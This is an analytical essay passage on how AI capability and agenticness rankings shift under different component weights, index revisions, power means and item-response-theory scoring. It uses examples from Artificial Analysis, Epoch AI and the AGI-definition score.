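Airi comes first under every weighting in both periods, but weights can't correct for its developer having done the scoring. A rough test is to lower all of Airi's levels by one. When idle, it would still dominate every other system. When engaged, it would still have the highest average, but Hermes and Manus would lead it in 2/9 of weightings, because both would then be ahead on environmental agency and goal formation. (The simple formula doesn't cover cases with two such components, but the same exponential draws give the answer.)

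### How much idle behavior counts

Combining the engaged and idle averages would require one more weight, and this weight affects the ranking more than the other seven do. Let e be the weight on the engaged average, with 1 − e on the idle average and equal weights on the components. Multiplying the blended scores by seven gives these totals:

- Claude Code: 16e + 4(1 − e) = 4 + 12e
- ChatGPT: 11e + 6(1 − e) = 6 + 5e
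- Siri: 12e + 2(1 − e) = 2 + 10e

ChatGPT passes Siri when e is below 4/5, Claude Code when e is below 2/7, and Manus, whose total is 5 + 12e, when e is below 1/7. Airi stays first and Hermes second, except that Manus ties with Hermes if idle behavior doesn't count.

| Weight on engaged behavior | Third to sixth place |
|---|---|
| Above 4/5 | Manus, Claude Code, Siri, ChatGPT |
| Between 2/7 and 4/5 | Manus, Claude Code, ChatGPT, Siri |
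| Between 1/7 and 2/7 | Manus, ChatGPT, Claude Code, Siri |
| Below 1/7 | ChatGPT, Manus, Claude Code, Siri |

A builder might set e to the share of the day in which people use a system. ChatGPT would then rank above Claude Code for anyone who uses them less than about 6.9 hours a day, and above Manus for anyone who uses them less than about 3.4 hours a day. This is a strange result for a buyer, because the less someone used a coding agent, the more its idle behavior would count against it.

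ChatGPT can rise from last place to third, even though its comparisons with Claude Code and Siri barely depend on the component weights within either period. On the engaged scores, Claude Code leads ChatGPT in 35 of every 36 weightings, and Siri dominates ChatGPT. On the idle scores, ChatGPT dominates Claude Code and leads Siri in 17 of every 18 weightings. A builder who tested only the seven component weights in one period would find both comparisons very robust, but their direction would depend on the period chosen. If all 14 scores are separate components and every weighting is equally likely, ChatGPT leads Claude Code in 3/16 of weightings.

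The choice of components can therefore matter more than their weights. This also holds when comparing Waymo with Claude. Chan and colleagues have no component for breadth, and if an index also left out generality, Waymo would score at least as high as Claude on every remaining component. If the index instead left out either autonomy or efficacy and weighted the other three components equally, the two systems would tie.

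## What happens when AI capability indices are reweighted or revised

Indices of AI capability can show how a long ranking behaves when its publisher changes the formula. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table and Presgraves's table are too short for this, since they cover only ten systems between them. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists 85 models with their scores on one such index, which Artificial Analysis calculates and has revised at least five times this year.

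These indices measure how well a model does a task it is given, which is only part of agenticness. They therefore provide evidence about how easily rankings change, but not about which system is most agentic.

### Nine tests and their weights

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, and each category gets 25% of the weight.

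| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for office tasks | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automates workflows in business software | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
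| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | Yes |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows in a terminal | 15% | Yes |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without making them up | 15% | No |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

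Artificial Analysis runs models in its own test environments, so its index scores don't reflect the permissions that a deployer would set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, tests that involve tools carry 70% of the index's weight, so someone could mistake the index for a measure of agenticness.

AA-Briefcase has no natural percentage score. Graders compare pairs of models' work, and the results give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Raschka (2026), who tracks the index in an online gallery of language models, gives the conversion as (Elo − 500) / 2,000, cut off at 0 and 1, which fixes the goalposts at 500 and 2,500. With a 15% weight, an extra 100 Elo points adds 0.75 to a model's total. With an upper goalpost of 2,000, it would add 1 point, equal to the published gap between first and second place.

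### Reweighting the top two

Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Artificial Analysis gives scores for the top two on four tests that together carry half the weight:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 42 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 63 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 72 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 64 |

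Astra is ahead on this half of the index, by 58.7 to 57.3 at the official weights and by 60.3 to 58.5 at equal weights. Opus therefore owes its first place to the other five tests. Dropping HLE-Diamond, the only one of the four without tools, widens Astra's lead to 57.4 against 54.6. If CritPt goes too, on the grounds that solving physics problems with a Python tool isn't very agentic, the two models tie at 52.5. (Astra's CritPt score is from its "high" effort setting and the rest are from "max", so these sums may flatter it a little.)

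Raising the Science category's weight from 25% to about 35% would also produce a tie between Astra and Opus. Astra averages 66.6 on Science and Opus 59.8, while the published totals imply that Opus leads by about 3.6 points on the other three categories combined. Because the totals are rounded, the Science weight needed for a tie could be anywhere from 25% to 42%.

Each of six models beats all the others on at least one test, so the order of any two of the six depends on the weights. The "benefit of the doubt" method would put all six in joint first place, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but is 12 points behind Opus overall.

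The effort setting, which controls how much computing a model uses on each task, affects scores far more than any of these changes. Opus scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task. A leaderboard that lists only the model's name doesn't show which setting produced the score, and for Opus that can make a difference of 23 points.

### What revisions do to the gaps

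The top open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and is 12 points behind in version 5. An open-weights model is one that anyone can download, although Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released its weights.

New and upgraded tests account for nearly all of the wider gap. Version 5 added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, replaced CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam with harder or cleaner versions, updated AA-Omniscience, and removed three older tests. Multiplying Kimi's deficit on each test by the test's weight gives its share of the 12 points:

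- Terminal-Bench-Science: 25 × 0.15 = 3.75
- HLE-Diamond: 31 × 0.10 = 3.1
- FrontierCode 2.0: at least 18 × 0.15 = 2.7
- CritPt: 16 × 0.10 = 1.6

These add up to at least 11 points. The more likely explanation seems to be that the older tests had become too easy to separate the models. Developers of open models could also be training them to do well on familiar public tests, which would leave them weaker on private ones, but Kimi's two largest deficits are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

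Something similar seems to have happened in June. MEO Advisors copied the scores on June 7, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1 nine days later:

| Model | June 7 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

The top two kept their order, but MiniMax lost its 3-point lead over DeepSeek and went from about 7 points behind Opus to 12 points behind. The June 7 figures are secondhand and may come from different effort settings, so the exact changes are somewhat uncertain.

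Even maintenance of an index can move a model's score by more than the gap between the top models. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the models it uses to grade answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

Removing easy questions from a test also increases its effective weight in an index, even if its assigned weight stays the same. The full CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. If Opus and Astra would both get all 30 right, their 11-point gap would shrink to 6.3 points on the full test. Cutting the easy questions therefore has the same effect on their order as raising CritPt's weight by 75%. Conversely, a saturated test, on which every model scores near the top, has almost no effect on the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science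 questions, in September for this reason.

Each revision also leaves some systems without a current score. On November 2, Raschka's gallery listed 87 models with pages on Artificial Analysis's site, but only 15 had a version 5 total.

### An AGI score with ten equal parts

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a score to say how close a model is to a fixed target. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human ability tests. Each ability counts for 10%:

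| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no weights can reverse their order. But reweighting can still change the scores themselves, which people quote as measures of level. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent at all. If memory storage had 30% of the weight and the other abilities' weights shrank in proportion, GPT-5's score would drop from 57%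 to 44%.

The score is a poor measure of agenticness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the score's psychometric structure excludes autonomous agency. Planning is included as a tenth of on-the-spot reasoning, so it makes up 1% of the total, compared with 10% for speed.

### Replacing the average with a stricter one

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that strength in one ability shouldn't hide the absence of another. He recalculates the score with power means, which penalize low components more as the exponent p falls, and then averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1.

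| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

The 16% is largely an artifact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and his result corresponds to a floor of one millionth of the full score. A floor of 1% would have given 39%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between those floors, yet the choice more than doubles the result. Fourati also calculates that if a future model raised memory storage to 30% and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while the geometric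 mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

The 24% also depends on the range of p. The score is close to zero for almost every p below 0, so averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give about 46%. Fourati defends the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 Pro got about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and that GPT-4 got about 6% on another hard test. This is weak support, because benchmarks vary so much in difficulty that one can be found to match almost any figure.

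His objection to full compensation is still fair, and a second dataset shows how it can change a ranking. He takes 17 benchmark scores from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025. The means below use those scores, and the last column averages only the three tests of agentic coding and tool use.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Agentic tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
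| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 49.0 |

GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, but Claude leads on the geometric mean because of a single test. On that test, ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures understanding of computer screens, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. GPT-5.1's lead on the arithmetic mean has a robustness of just 5% by Foster and colleagues' measure. On the agentic tests, Claude leads GPT-5.1 by only 0.2 points, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro grows from 1 point to 19.

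Gemini 3 Pro's first place is very secure by comparison. Its lead has a robustness of 99% against GPT-5.1 and 94% against Claude. Claude beat it on only one test, the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. But Google chose the 17 tests, and reweighting them can't show which tests a different evaluator would have included.

### Letting the data set the weights

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale without asking anyone for weights. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

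s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates all three together by looking for the values that best reproduce the observed scores.

Fitting the statistical model determines the weights. In the standard version, a benchmark's weight in estimating C is proportional to α²s(1 − s), where s is the AI model's score. With α = 1, this expression is 0.25 for an AI model scoring 50% and 0.05 for one scoring 95%, so a nearly saturated benchmark counts about a fifth as much. Doubling α quadruples the weight. One benchmark can therefore matter a lot for weak AI models and hardly at all for strong ones, which fixed weights don't allow.

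This method suits a field that moves as fast as AI because models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap, and the publisher can add hard benchmarks without starting a new scale. Artificial Analysis uses the same theory in its separate Progress Index so that people can compare models released years apart. But the method assumes a single hidden quantity, as the unobserved components model behind the WGI does, so it treats an AI model's uneven strengths as error.

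Epoch AI partly makes up for this by also publishing scores for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so the overall ranking puts the two models in the wrong order for anyone who wants a coding agent.

Leads of this size may not last anyway. *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 166, 2 points more than in Lee's comparison, probably because Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as new results arrive. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the model. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A direct comparison is more useful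 than separate margins of error because the scores of models tested on the same benchmarks share some of the same errors.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI also tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score in October, at 65%.

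Newer versions of both models came out in November and roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

The October round had only 11 tasks, so doing much better on three or four of them is enough for a 17-point lead. The lead is therefore an imprecise measure of the gap between the models, but it does show that models tied on a capability index can differ greatly in useful work. Hong and colleagues suggest that such differences arise partly because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models for the tests. The work tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools, so they come closer to testing agenticness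 than most benchmarks do, although people still set every task.

A different set of realistic tasks gives the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch AI chose tasks from its own work. Both choices are reasonable, and a buyer should probably trust whichever set looks more like their own work.

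Earlier research would lead us to expect disagreements like this. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt compared benchmarks to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and measured how much the order of the models differed between tasks in each benchmark. They then made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding irrelevant models to the benchmarks that combine rankings. The more the order differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking moved, just as country indices are less robust when their components disagree.
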